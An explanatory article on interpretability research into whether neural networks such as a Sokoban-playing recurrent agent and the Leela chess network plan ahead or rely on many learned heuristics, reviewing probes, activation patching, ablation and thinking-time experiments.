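# Telling unified planning from a heuristic ensemble: the tests and what they have shown

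## What do the two accounts claim, and what must a test do to separate them?

Some neural networks act as though they plan ahead. For example, a chess network gives up a knight and delivers checkmate with a rook on its next turn. Researchers disagree about how such networks do this. On one account, the network runs a planning process that generates sequences of future actions, estimates where they lead and uses the result to choose a move. On the other, it has learned many simple rules, each tied to some feature of the present situation, and their combined effect only resembles planning. This is a question for interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies what computations a trained network performs. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the answer might help people anticipate what future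 networks will be able to do.

Sokoban is a simple case: a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets on a grid of walls and floor. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the problem becomes apparent. The standard research levels are ten-by-ten grids with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The general game is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method for solving it stays fast as the levels grow.

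Suppose a network pushes a box past the nearest target and onto a farther one, which leaves a clear route for the other three boxes. A planner would do this because it had traced both routes and found that the short one blocks everything else. A network without a plan might choose the same push by adding up scores from rules it learned over many training levels. One rule might lower the score of pushes toward a target at the mouth of a corridor, another might raise the score of moves that fill a dead-end target early, and a third might lower the score of pushes toward an empty corner. Since both networks would make the same push, watching the game can't show which account is right.

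### The networks under study

Most of the Sokoban evidence comes from one small family of networks. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepMind's Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, in which training rewards good play and adjusts the weights, and it has no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Between moves, the network keeps an internal state laid out like the board, with a stack of numbers for every square. In the usual version, DRC(3,3), three layers run three times before each move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy, a very small network with 1.29 million parameters, on 900,000 levels.

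Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. Researchers who look for planning inside the network switch the search off and use "Leela" to mean the network alone. It is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word. From one position, in one pass, it computes a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the game's result. Jenner and colleagues put its rating on the chess site Lichess above 2600 even without search. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Leela's training games come from self-play with the search switched on, and the move-choosing part of the network learns to match how often the search visited each move. Training therefore pushes Leela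 to reproduce a planner's output, whatever internal computation it uses to do so.

### What counts as planning

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether the DRC agent plans or merely runs on "complex learned heuristics". They needed a definition of planning that did not assume an explicit model of the world. They defined a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, and said that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

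The conditions exclude a network that computes only a score for the next move, since it forms no plan, and one that retrieves a stored sequence because the position looks familiar, since it evaluates nothing. They also exclude a plan that is present in the activations but has no effect on behaviour. A plan can influence behaviour without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues found chess puzzles in which Leela's look-ahead worked normally but its last layers overrode the answer. Evaluation is the hardest condition to establish. Bush and colleagues show internal traces in which a route first runs into an obstacle and then bends round it, and they offer these as qualitative evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. That is a natural reading, though a rule that erases any route beside a wall could leave a similar trace.

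Unified planning means one process that forms candidate sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and uses the result to guide action across many situations. A network that has only a small planner for corridors and another for open rooms does not meet this definition, even if each planner meets all the conditions above. From a state *s*, the unified process considers sequences *p* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), predicts an outcome *T*(*s*, *p*) for each, assigns the outcome a value *V*, and favours the first action of the sequence with the highest *V*(*T*(*s*, *p*)). A learned planner may do all of this roughly, with partial sequences and crude predictions.

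People often confuse planning with look-ahead, which is weaker and means using information about possible future moves to choose the present one. Search requires more. Taufeeque and colleagues defined it in 2024 as generating several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value. A chess network that follows the single line "knight sacrifice, pawn takes, rook mates" looks ahead, but it searches only if it also develops another line and compares the two.

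Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead. They tested one line of play per position and left open whether the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) gives evidence that Leela considers several move sequences and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. But Leela could consider several sequences without choosing among them by value.

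The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues reached a low-confidence negative conclusion about the DRC agent. It found a plan that drives behaviour, but no sign of rival plans with values attached. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then traced a case in which two equally good routes for one box compete, and the route with the stronger activation suppresses the other. This is arguably selection by value only in part, since the winner is generally the route that connects to its target first, and the network keeps no explicit count of the moves each route requires.

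Look-ahead by itself doesn't refute the heuristic account either. A pattern learned from thousands of games can span several moves. The rule "sacrifice the knight when the recapture opens a file to the king and a rook can reach it" involves a future rook move, but a network could apply it without simulating any moves.

### What counts as a heuristic ensemble

A heuristic is a simple learned rule that maps features of the present situation to a preference among actions, without working out consequences. Jenner and colleagues mention the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could learn to favour purely for its geometry. A heuristic ensemble is a large set of such rules that together produce behaviour. Each action *a* has a total score Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), where each rule *f*ᵢ has a weight *w*ᵢ and depends on the present state *s* and the action, but not on any predicted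 outcome.

The best-documented example of a heuristic ensemble comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analysed how several language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found individual neurons that respond to numerical patterns and raise the scores of answers that fit, but nothing like column subtraction. One neuron, for example, fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The model answers 158 because many neurons, responding to different patterns, each raise that number's score slightly. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, are enough to get the answers right, and the team matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of rule. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", which is also a common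 name for the ensemble account in general.

The finding shows that ordinary training can produce a model that relies on a loose collection of rules even when a short exact algorithm exists. But it concerns arithmetic rather than planning, so we can't draw direct conclusions from it about Sokoban or chess.

The ensemble account can be tested only if its rules are limited in some way. An ensemble with unlimited rules of unlimited complexity can reproduce any behaviour, and a planner can itself be made of heuristics. The version worth testing has rules that each cover a narrow range of situations and are learned from training examples, so it has few rules for situations with few examples.

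Possible systems range from a look-up table, which stores a move for every position, to brute-force tree search, which tries every continuation and uses no heuristics. Both networks fall between these extremes, and the dispute is about that middle range. The DRC agent has fewer than one and a half parameters per training level, hardly enough to store the solutions, and it solves levels that were not in its training set. Leela picks its move in a single pass through 15 layers, far too few to try every continuation.

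### Why success does not decide, and what would

Guez and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same Sokoban levels. After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99 percent of the test levels, a large ResNet (a deep image-processing network that does not loop) solved 96 percent, and a plain convolutional network solved 92 percent. The DRC agent's lead of three or seven points could come from planning or from a better set of rules. The ResNet cannot serve as a baseline without planning, because Bush and colleagues report evidence that a ResNet trained on Sokoban also plans.

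Guez and colleagues were content to judge planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should deny that a network plans if it has learned to emulate a planner with near-perfect fidelity. They preferred to measure whether an agent generalises across a huge space of layouts, learns from little data, and makes good use of extra time. These measures are enough for some purposes, but not for predicting what happens in unfamiliar situations, where an emulator and a planner can behave differently. Bush and colleagues make the related objection that some other mechanism might produce planning-like behaviour only in the environments researchers have examined.

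A useful test turns on an observation that is much more probable under one account than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this:

P(result | unified planning) ÷ P(result | heuristic ensemble)

By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of planning after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. We call an observation a signature if its ratio differs from 1.

Some invented numbers, purely for illustration, show how much depends on the denominator. Suppose a planner would show a certain result with probability 0.9 and an ensemble with probability 0.6. The ratio is 1.5, and someone who started at even odds ends up 60 percent confident of planning. Now suppose a planner would show some other result with probability only 0.6, but an ensemble with probability 0.1. The ratio is 6, and even odds become 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. Planning predicts this result less firmly,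 yet it is a far better test when it comes out positive. (When it comes out negative the order flips. Absence of the 0.9-against-0.6 result cuts the odds to a quarter, since 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, while absence of the 0.6-against-0.1 result cuts them only to four ninths.)

Nobody can put exact figures on these probabilities for a real network, and the denominator is the harder one to estimate because it depends on how capable an ensemble one assumes. Comparing the two is still useful, because a finding that is "consistent with planning" cannot count as evidence for planning over an ensemble until someone has considered how often an ensemble would produce it.

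The ratios for two results can be multiplied only if the results are independent under each account. Otherwise, the ratio for the second result has to take the first as given. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two results each have a ratio of 6 and rest on the same assumption. Suppose also that an ensemble that has produced the first result by violating that assumption has a 0.5 probability of producing the second. If the planner's probability stays at 0.6, the second result contributes 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and the combined ratio is 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 rather than 36.

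Jenner and colleagues' study of look-ahead in Leela has this problem. All three parts of its evidence come from one set of about 22,500 puzzles, chosen because Leela solves them and a weaker version of Leela does not. This was a sensible way to remove easy positions, but it skewed the sample. In 83 percent of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent in the original collection. The effects are also weaker where the squares differ. If Leela has special machinery for sacrifices, a possibility the team raises, that machinery could inflate all three parts of the evidence.

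### Four signatures

Four kinds of observation have a reasonable chance of a ratio well away from 1.

1. With added computation, a planner can extend and repair its plan before it acts, so it should do better, above all on problems with long solutions, whereas an ensemble has its scores after one pass and should gain little from another.
2. In unrelated situations, a unified planner should rely on the same components, so that damage to them hurts everywhere, whereas an ensemble should draw on different rules and suffer only local damage.
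3. After a change midway, a planner should revise every later step that depended on the altered fact and keep the rest, whereas an ensemble should react only where the change triggers a rule, which can leave steps that no longer fit together.
4. In its errors, a planner should fail where a problem outruns its depth or where it mispredicts a consequence, whereas an ensemble should fail where a situation looks unlike its training, even if the solution is short.

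### The tools, and the difference between present and used

Some of these observations require looking inside the network, at its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) or its weights (the numbers fixed by training). Each tool for this has its own limits, but the basic ideas are simple.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes that take the DRC agent's 32 activations for one square and predict which direction the next box to leave that square will move, or that no box will leave it. Each probe has only 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. As a check, they trained similar probes on the raw board, and those did far worse.

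Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one piece added or removed, then copied the activations for a single square at a single layer from the altered run into the original. At layer 10, when that square was the destination of the player's second move from the puzzle position, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50 percent to 13 percent.

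Ablation removes or zeroes a component to see what depends on it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) zeroed the connections through which "down" routes and "right" routes suppress each other in the DRC agent, and both routes then stayed active. Steering adds to or scales activations or weights to push behaviour in a chosen direction. The same team multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend a route from square to square, and an agent trained only on ten-by-ten boards then solved a forty-by-forty level.

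Individual neurons in language models often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers need another tool to study these models. A transcoder is an auxiliary model that re-expresses one layer's computation as sparse features, most of them zero on any given input, in the hope that each stands for a concept people can name. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders on the Qwen-3 language models. In a sentence about someone who handles financial records, they found that features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the word "an".

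Probes are the easiest of these tools to over-interpret. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6... A probe could predict its output many steps ahead because the current number determines all the later ones, but the model has no plan. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. Testing whether the network uses that information requires changing it and checking whether behaviour changes to match.

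Taufeeque and colleagues ran both checks on the DRC agent in 2024, and the results did not match. A probe for the agent's own future steps scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. But when the team edited the activations to change what that probe read, the agent's action changed to match only 7 percent of the time. A probe for the future movements of boxes scored only somewhat higher, at 86, but edits based on it worked 49 percent of the time. The 2025 study traced the discrepancy partly to the earlier probes having put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, as well as on the channels that carry it.

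## Does getting better with more computation show that a system is planning?

Improvement with extra computation is the easiest sign of planning to test, because it doesn't require looking inside the network. A researcher lets the system run longer before it acts and counts how many more problems it solves. But many processes improve with time without planning, so improvement alone is weak evidence of planning. A more useful, specific prediction comes from how the computation needed to find a plan grows with the plan's length.

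### What each account predicts

Suppose every state offers b moves and the solution is d moves long. A planner that tries every sequence has to examine about b^d of them. With three moves per state and a twelve-move solution, that is 3^12 = 531,441 sequences. If the planner also searches backward from the goal, the two searches can meet in the middle after six moves each, which reduces the number to about 2b^(d/2), or 2 × 3^6 = 1,458. This works only if the planner has a description of the goal and can trace moves in reverse, as it can with boxes and targets in Sokoban.

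By the same formulas, if each state has three possible moves, doubling the computation lets the exhaustive planner look about 0.63 moves further ahead and the two-ended planner about 1.26.

A network like the DRC agent could do much better, because it updates every square of the board at once. If each pass extends a route by one square, a route of L squares takes L passes, or L/2 if the network extends it from both ends. Doubling the passes then doubles the longest route it can complete.

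Whether depth grows slowly or quickly, extra passes should help a planner little on problems with short solutions, which it has already solved, and much more on problems with long ones. The longest solution it can find should also keep getting longer as the number of passes increases.

An ensemble that finishes in one pass gains nothing from a second. Inside a recurrent network, though, which feeds its own state back in, it might gain something by adjusting its earlier scores. For example, a rule could lower the score of a push toward a target that another box is already heading for. If each round of adjustment is smaller than the last, a simple model of the solve rate S after n extra passes is

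S(n) = S_max − c·r^n

where c is the total gain available and r is a number between 0 and 1. If r is 0.5, six passes deliver 98 percent of the gain. Nothing in the ensemble account ties r to the length of the solution, so long and short problems should level off at about the same point.

### Thinking time in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues ran the basic experiment on trained DRC agents. For up to ten steps at the start of each level, they replaced the agent's actions with one that does nothing, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. Five networks each played the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and performance improved by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory isn't laid out like the board, showed no such gain. This comparison is weak because such networks play Sokoban poorly anyway. A larger version solved only 74 percent of the ordinary levels,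 far fewer than the DRC agent.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues call these forced pauses "thinking steps". Six of them raised their own agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percent, and performance dropped slightly beyond sixteen. Their 2025 paper gives the same figure for a network that receives the first observation ten times. The 2024 agent solves 76.6 percent of these levels without thinking steps, so if the 4.7 is in percentage points, the pauses let it solve about a fifth of the levels it would otherwise fail.

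The levels that gained most were roughly the ones we would expect if the agent were planning. Levels with longer optimal solutions gained more, as did levels where putting the first box on a target early can block the rest. On the latter, the agent without thinking steps put the first box on a target about four steps too early, and six thinking steps prevented this mistake.

They also compared the benefit of thinking time on each level with the work that level takes A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the most promising partial solution, and found no correlation. This is evidence against the agent running something like A* internally, but only weak evidence against planning in general. A network that extends routes across the whole board at once should need time in proportion to the length of a route, regardless of how many alternatives A* had to examine.

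The team considers the evidence compatible with search, but also with the agent "iteratively refining its plan with heuristics".

On boards this small, both accounts predict the early levelling-off, so it isn't evidence for the ensemble account over planning. The 2025 paper found that routes grow by a few squares per tick, which is one run through the agent's three layers. The agent runs three ticks per step, so six thinking steps give it 18 ticks. At two squares per tick, a route could cover 36 of the 64 squares inside the walls in that time, so a planner would have little left to do.

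Larger boards should therefore separate the accounts better, but the results on them are mixed. The standard agent accepts only ten-by-ten boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final layers with a simple readout that works at any size. They tested this version with between 2 and 128 thinking steps on collections of levels written for human players. On most collections, the agent did somewhat better with two to four steps, and adding more didn't help further. It needed all 128 steps to solve one level in the XSokoban collection.

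They also built levels in which the agent must take boxes through a series of zig-zag lanes. It solved levels up to fifteen by fifteen, with five lanes. On larger ones it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the whole route. This doesn't fit well with the simple view that a longer route only takes more passes. The network's representation of a long route may fade before the route is complete. That would fit a later result, in which the team got the network to solve a forty-by-forty level by strengthening the weights that extend a route.

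### Agents that buy their own time

The DRC agent also takes extra time without being forced to. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often walks in a circle near the start of a level and returns to the same state. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points, so circling only loses reward unless the extra time helps the agent later.

The team tested that explanation in three ways. When they gave the agent thinking steps at the start, about 75 percent of the circles disappeared. The plan that their probes read from the agent's activations changed 60 percent faster during circles than at other times. And when they retrained the agent with a do-nothing action that carried a small bonus, it waited more and circled less, but the total number of steps it spent on the two stayed the same. These results seem hard to explain as aimless wandering.

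Pacing is good evidence that the agent benefits from extra computation and learned during training to obtain it, but weaker evidence about what the computation does. A heuristic ensemble could also pace if one rule favoured harmless moves whenever no push had a clearly high score, and if the scores grew clearer with each pass. Even a much smaller DRC agent, with one layer that runs once per step, paces, although the plan in its activations is reliable only over the short term.

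Bush and colleagues studied when, during training, their agent began to benefit from extra time. They saved a copy after every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the agent's future movements and box pushes, and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when they held it still for the first five steps. The two measures correlated strongly, and copies with a poorly formed plan gained little from waiting. The benefit also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to improve its plan while it waited.

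We would expect this if the agent uses the time to work on its plan. But all fifty copies come from a single training run, in which nearly everything about the agent improves together. An early copy that plays erratically would score badly on both measures whatever its mechanism, because its future moves are hard to predict and a pause doesn't help a player that fails for other reasons. Comparing equally skilled copies from several runs would be more convincing.

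### Networks that run longer than they did in training

Other researchers have trained recurrent networks on small problems and tested them on much larger ones. These networks produce a whole answer at once, such as the path through a maze, and revise it on every pass. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained such networks with a fixed number of passes. The networks solved few harder problems with that number of passes, but began to solve them when allowed more. This matches the prediction that a planning system can solve harder problems when given more computation.

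Newer results show how fragile the effect is. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on nine-by-nine mazes. With standard training, the networks solved 99.9 percent of thirteen-by-thirteen mazes but averaged only 74 percent on thirty-one-by-thirty-one mazes. That average combines one run that solved nearly every maze with another that stalled at about 48 percent, even after 300 passes. The two runs had the same design but different random seeds, and their scores on the thirteen-by-thirteen mazes were almost identical. Good performance near the training size therefore could not have shown which network had learned a procedure that works on much larger mazes.

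The paper's main contribution is a different training method, which replaces each correct answer with slightly blurred versions of it and adds a second network that scores the outputs. Networks trained this way solved 99.9 percent of the large mazes. Their architecture was the same, so a failure to scale may come from unstable training rather than the lack of a suitable procedure.

Running a network for too many passes can also make its answers worse, which researchers call overthinking. On chess puzzles, Tran and colleagues' standard network reached 81 percent after 30 passes but fell below 1 percent after 50, losing the right answers it had found to most puzzles. The collapse largely went away when the team exposed the network to longer runs during training, and it then scored 83.5 percent after 50 passes. So although a planner should keep a winning move once it has found one, overthinking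 is better evidence of how the network was trained than of whether it plans.

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) had already found that networks that see the problem only at the start suffer from overthinking, meaning their performance gets worse when they run for too many steps. The DRC agent receives the board again on every tick, which may be why its performance drops so little beyond sixteen thinking steps.

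The result that best fits the ensemble account comes from Sudoku. Tran and colleagues trained a small recurrent model on puzzles with 20 percent of the squares hidden, then tested it on puzzles with more squares hidden. With half the squares hidden, doubling the depth of computation from 42 to 84 raised accuracy only from 32.3 to 32.6 percent. With 30 percent hidden, accuracy stayed at 95.5 percent. If the model were planning, the extra computation should have helped most on the harder puzzles, but it barely helped there. The researchers suggest that such models lack explicit mechanisms for checking answers, exploring alternatives and backtracking. However, the model may already have stopped improving by depth 42. Results from much shallower runs would show whether accuracy levelled off later on the harder puzzles than on the easier ones.

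### The same pattern without a plan

The larger problem for the inference is that tasks with no planning in them can show the full interaction between difficulty and computation. One task in Bansal and colleagues' study is the prefix sum, in which the network reads a string of ones and zeros and reports at each position whether the running total is odd or even. Networks trained on 32-digit strings generally needed fewer passes for 24-digit strings. Longer strings need more computation because information has to travel from one end to the other, but the task has no actions to choose between.

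Extra computation can also help a network solve mazes without forming or comparing candidate routes. You can solve a maze without loops by filling in its dead ends. You turn any open square with walls on three sides into wall, except the start and the exit, and repeat until no such squares are left. The remaining squares form the solution. A network could apply this rule to every square at once, and it would need more passes for mazes with longer dead ends. It would solve large mazes after training on small ones and would benefit from extra time.

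How strongly the interaction supports planning depends heavily on the alternative being considered. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the interaction would appear with probability 0.8 in a planner, 0.05 in an ensemble that finishes in one pass, and 0.7 in a network that applies a set of local rules repeatedly. The likelihood ratio in favor of planning is then 16 against the one-pass ensemble but only about 1.1 against the repeated rules. The DRC agent's gains from thinking time make the one-pass ensemble unlikely, but only examining the mechanism can settle whether the agent's passes predict the consequences of pushes or merely tidy up a pattern of arrows.

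### Language models that loop, wait or write

Language models can spend extra computation in several ways, which don't all test the same thing. The closest match to a DRC agent's thinking steps is the loops of a looped (or recurrent-depth) model, which runs the same block of layers several times before it produces the next word. Each loop can build on the result of the one before. The prediction for DRC agents also applies here, so a model that plans internally should need more loops for problems with more dependent steps.

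Filler tokens are meaningless symbols, such as dots, that the model processes between the question and its answer. In an ordinary transformer they allow more parallel computation, but information still passes through the same number of layers before the answer. This might help a model weigh more alternatives at once, but it doesn't let the model carry out a longer chain of dependent steps within one pass. A gain from filler therefore wouldn't be the gain that the scaling argument predicts.

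When repeating the prompt improves a model's performance, the explanation may be more mundane than planning. Most language models process text from left to right, so the early words of a question can't draw on the later ones. In a second copy, every word can draw on the whole of the first copy, so the model might improve simply because it has processed the question properly.

When a model reasons in text, each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so the text serves as a memory that lets it write down a plan, notice a problem and try something else. Any gain comes from the model and its text together, and doesn't show that the network plans within a single pass. Gains from sampling many answers and keeping the best don't show this either. If a model gets a puzzle right one time in five, ten independent attempts with a perfect checker will succeed 89 percent of the time, even if every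 attempt comes from heuristics.

### Controls that make the test informative

Extra computation can seem to help more on levels with long solutions just because the agent fails those levels more often. Suppose extra steps turn one failure in five into a success, regardless of solution length. If the agent already solves 95 percent of short levels and 50 percent of long ones, its success rate rises by one percentage point on the short levels and ten on the long ones. A fair test compares long and short levels that the agent solves equally often without extra steps.

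This may matter for the Sokoban results. Taufeeque and colleagues found that, as training went on, the benefit of eight thinking steps shrank on medium levels and grew on hard ones. Over roughly the same period, the agent's success rate on medium levels without those steps rose from 48 to 77 percent, which left fewer failures for them to fix. Guez and colleagues also built the medium set by keeping only levels that a small DRC network failed to solve in ten attempts, with its memory wiped at every step. The same network solved about 95 percent of easy levels. The medium set is therefore useful for detecting a benefit from extra passes, but a poor guide to the size of that benefit in Sokoban generally.

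Resetting part of the hidden state, the memory that the network carries from step to step, can show whether the extra time helped by letting the network build something up. Resetting all of it after a pause is uninformative, since that puts the agent back where it began. In ordinary play, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the carried-over contents of the 59 channels that hold routes, and the solve rate dropped by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 percent. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 route channels at random still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 percent. If erasing the route channels after a forced pause removed the 4.7 percent gain, that would tie the gain to the routes. Showing the agent a different level during the pause would also help, by testing whether the network merely needs a few passes to warm up.

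It also helps to measure the plan at every tick of computation, not only the final result. Bush and colleagues did this over the fifteen ticks the agent gets by staying still for five steps, and their probes predicted its later behaviour increasingly well. The score measures agreement with what the agent went on to do, so although they treat the rise as an improvement in the plan, it would also occur if the agent were settling on a bad one. A more direct measure would take the route from the activations at each tick, play it out in a copy of the game and check whether it solves the level. If the agent plans, the route should first work at a later tick when the solution is longer.

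Some networks have no way to add passes. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet that keeps no memory between moves. Its plan did not improve as it spent more steps in a level, but it did improve from the early layers to the middle ones. Researchers can still follow how a plan develops in such a network, but only layer by layer within a single pass.

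## Is one mechanism reused in unrelated situations?

Extra thinking time helps a planner, but it can also help a network that only repeats local rules. To tell the two apart, researchers need to find out which parts of the network produce the behavior and whether the same parts produce it in other situations. A unified planner should use the same components for different goals, for short and long plans, and for problems that look different but have the same structure. A heuristic ensemble should use different rules, and usually different components, in a new kind of situation.

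A shared mechanism is stronger evidence of planning when the situations differ more. A single rule about rooks and open files could cover two chess puzzles that both end with a rook giving checkmate at the edge of the board, but it couldn't cover both a chess puzzle and a train timetable.

### A measure of reuse

Ablation offers a direct way to measure reuse. Take two contexts, A and B, and find the components that matter most in each, using only problems from that context. Then let the network work on problems from B while you ablate A's components, B's components, or a random set of the same size from the same layers. If D is the drop in the success rate on B, then

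transfer = (D_A − D_random) ÷ (D_B − D_random)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablating B's own components lowers success on B by 50 percentage points, ablating A's components lowers it by 40, and ablating the random set lowers it by 5. Transfer is then (40 − 5) ÷ (50 − 5) = 0.78. A value of 1 means that A's components matter as much for B as B's own do, and 0 means they matter no more than random ones. A unified planner should score near 1 and an ensemble near 0.

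A high score can also result from general damage, because the network has to register where the walls are and produce a move in every Sokoban level, and damage to either function ruins play everywhere. The test therefore needs a third context with the same board and moves but almost nothing to plan, such as levels where each box sits right beside its target. If ablating A's components lowered success there by 38 points, the 0.78 would mostly reflect general damage, whereas a drop of only 8 points would make it much better evidence of a shared planner.

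Low scores are also ambiguous, because a planner might generate candidate moves with one set of components and evaluate them with several others, such as one for threats to the king and another for lost pieces. The components found in one context would then include evaluators that aren't used in the other, so the score could be low even if the same planner is at work in both.

The score is also unreliable when the denominator is small. If ablating B's own components lowers performance on B by only 8 points and ablating the random set lowers it by 5, a drop of 7 for A's components gives a transfer of 0.67, and a drop of 9 gives 1.33. The test is also worth running in both directions, because A's components may be enough for B even if B's are not enough for A.

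The main studies of chess and Sokoban networks did not calculate this ratio, but several of their experiments compare the same components across different situations, which gives some idea of what the ratio would be.

### The components behind Leela's look-ahead

To identify the components whose reuse is at issue in chess, Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's correct moves at least 50 percent probability and a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of them more than 10 percent. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply (the second move) at least 50 percent, so that there would be one predictable follow-up by the player (the third move) to look for.

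In a post accompanying Jenner and colleagues' paper, Jenner says the effects were small and noisy before the team used the weak network to filter the puzzles. He suspects that many of the unfiltered puzzles were easy enough to solve by pattern matching. If so, the look-ahead components do little in ordinary positions, which limits how widely Leela reuses them.

For activation patching, the team needed an altered copy of each puzzle. They generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle, each with one pawn added, one pawn removed or one other piece moved. They measured each change's effect in log odds, which are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for a probability p. They kept a candidate only if it pushed Leela's probability for the original best move below 10 percent while lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. This removed obvious changes that even the weak network reacts to,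 such as an enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece is about to land, and left changes whose importance only Leela detected.

In one of the puzzles, a knight moves to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should matter even though nothing lands there on the first move. Across the puzzles, patching the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which is the fall from 50 to 13 percent mentioned earlier. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the first move's destination and the square they had altered. Those effects averaged 0.55, which would lower 50 percent to 37 percent. The comparison is demanding because the third move's destination was chosen in advance, while the other square was picked for having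 the largest effect.

The team then looked for the components that carry this information. An attention head is a part of a transformer that copies information between positions, which in Leela are squares. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much information each square takes from every other. When the team patched Leela's 360 heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, its largest weight was for moving information from the third move's destination to the first move's, for example from h4 to g6. The team describes this as moving information "backward in time".

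Zeroing that single weight lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 cuts a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the effects in this work tend to be large where they appear, but that some puzzles show none even after the filtering.

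Other heads seem to work out what a future move would lead to. The team found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. If the third move was a rook move to h4, for example, they cut the flow of information out of h4 in the rook heads, except to the square the rook would come from. They used only puzzles whose solution continues past the third move, so that there was something left to work out. The cut lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. The same cut in the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

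These piece-movement heads are a plausible case of reuse. The same rook heads could serve a rook on its current square and one that will reach h4 only two moves later. Jenner and colleagues think it likely that the heads also do simpler jobs unrelated to look-ahead. An ensemble would also need to compute which squares a rook attacks, so both accounts predict general-purpose rook heads. The choice of the current move gets worse when those heads can't use information from a square the rook hasn't reached yet, and this narrower result does favour planning.

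The team also trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from the first move's. It was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela. It is less clear whether Leela uses the information the probe detects. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils Leela's play, but that arbitrary changes can spoil it about as much. The team has not shown that editing the activations can make Leela prepare for a different future move.

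### One head for many depths, but not for every kind of puzzle

The first sign that L12H12 is specialised comes from the original study. In puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, zeroing the one "backward" weight did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have another function in those puzzles.

Cruz went further and sorted puzzles by where the moves land. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. He then patched each head in each type of three-move puzzle.

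| Type | What happens | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | The opponent captures, and the player recaptures on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The opponent replies elsewhere, and the player captures the piece that replied | None strongly |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None strongly |

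If A is the 112 puzzles and B is the 111 puzzles, transfer would probably be low, at least for these heads. There is too little evidence to judge the last two types. Cruz patched one head at a time, and if Leela spreads a job over many heads, it could still do that job after losing any one of them.

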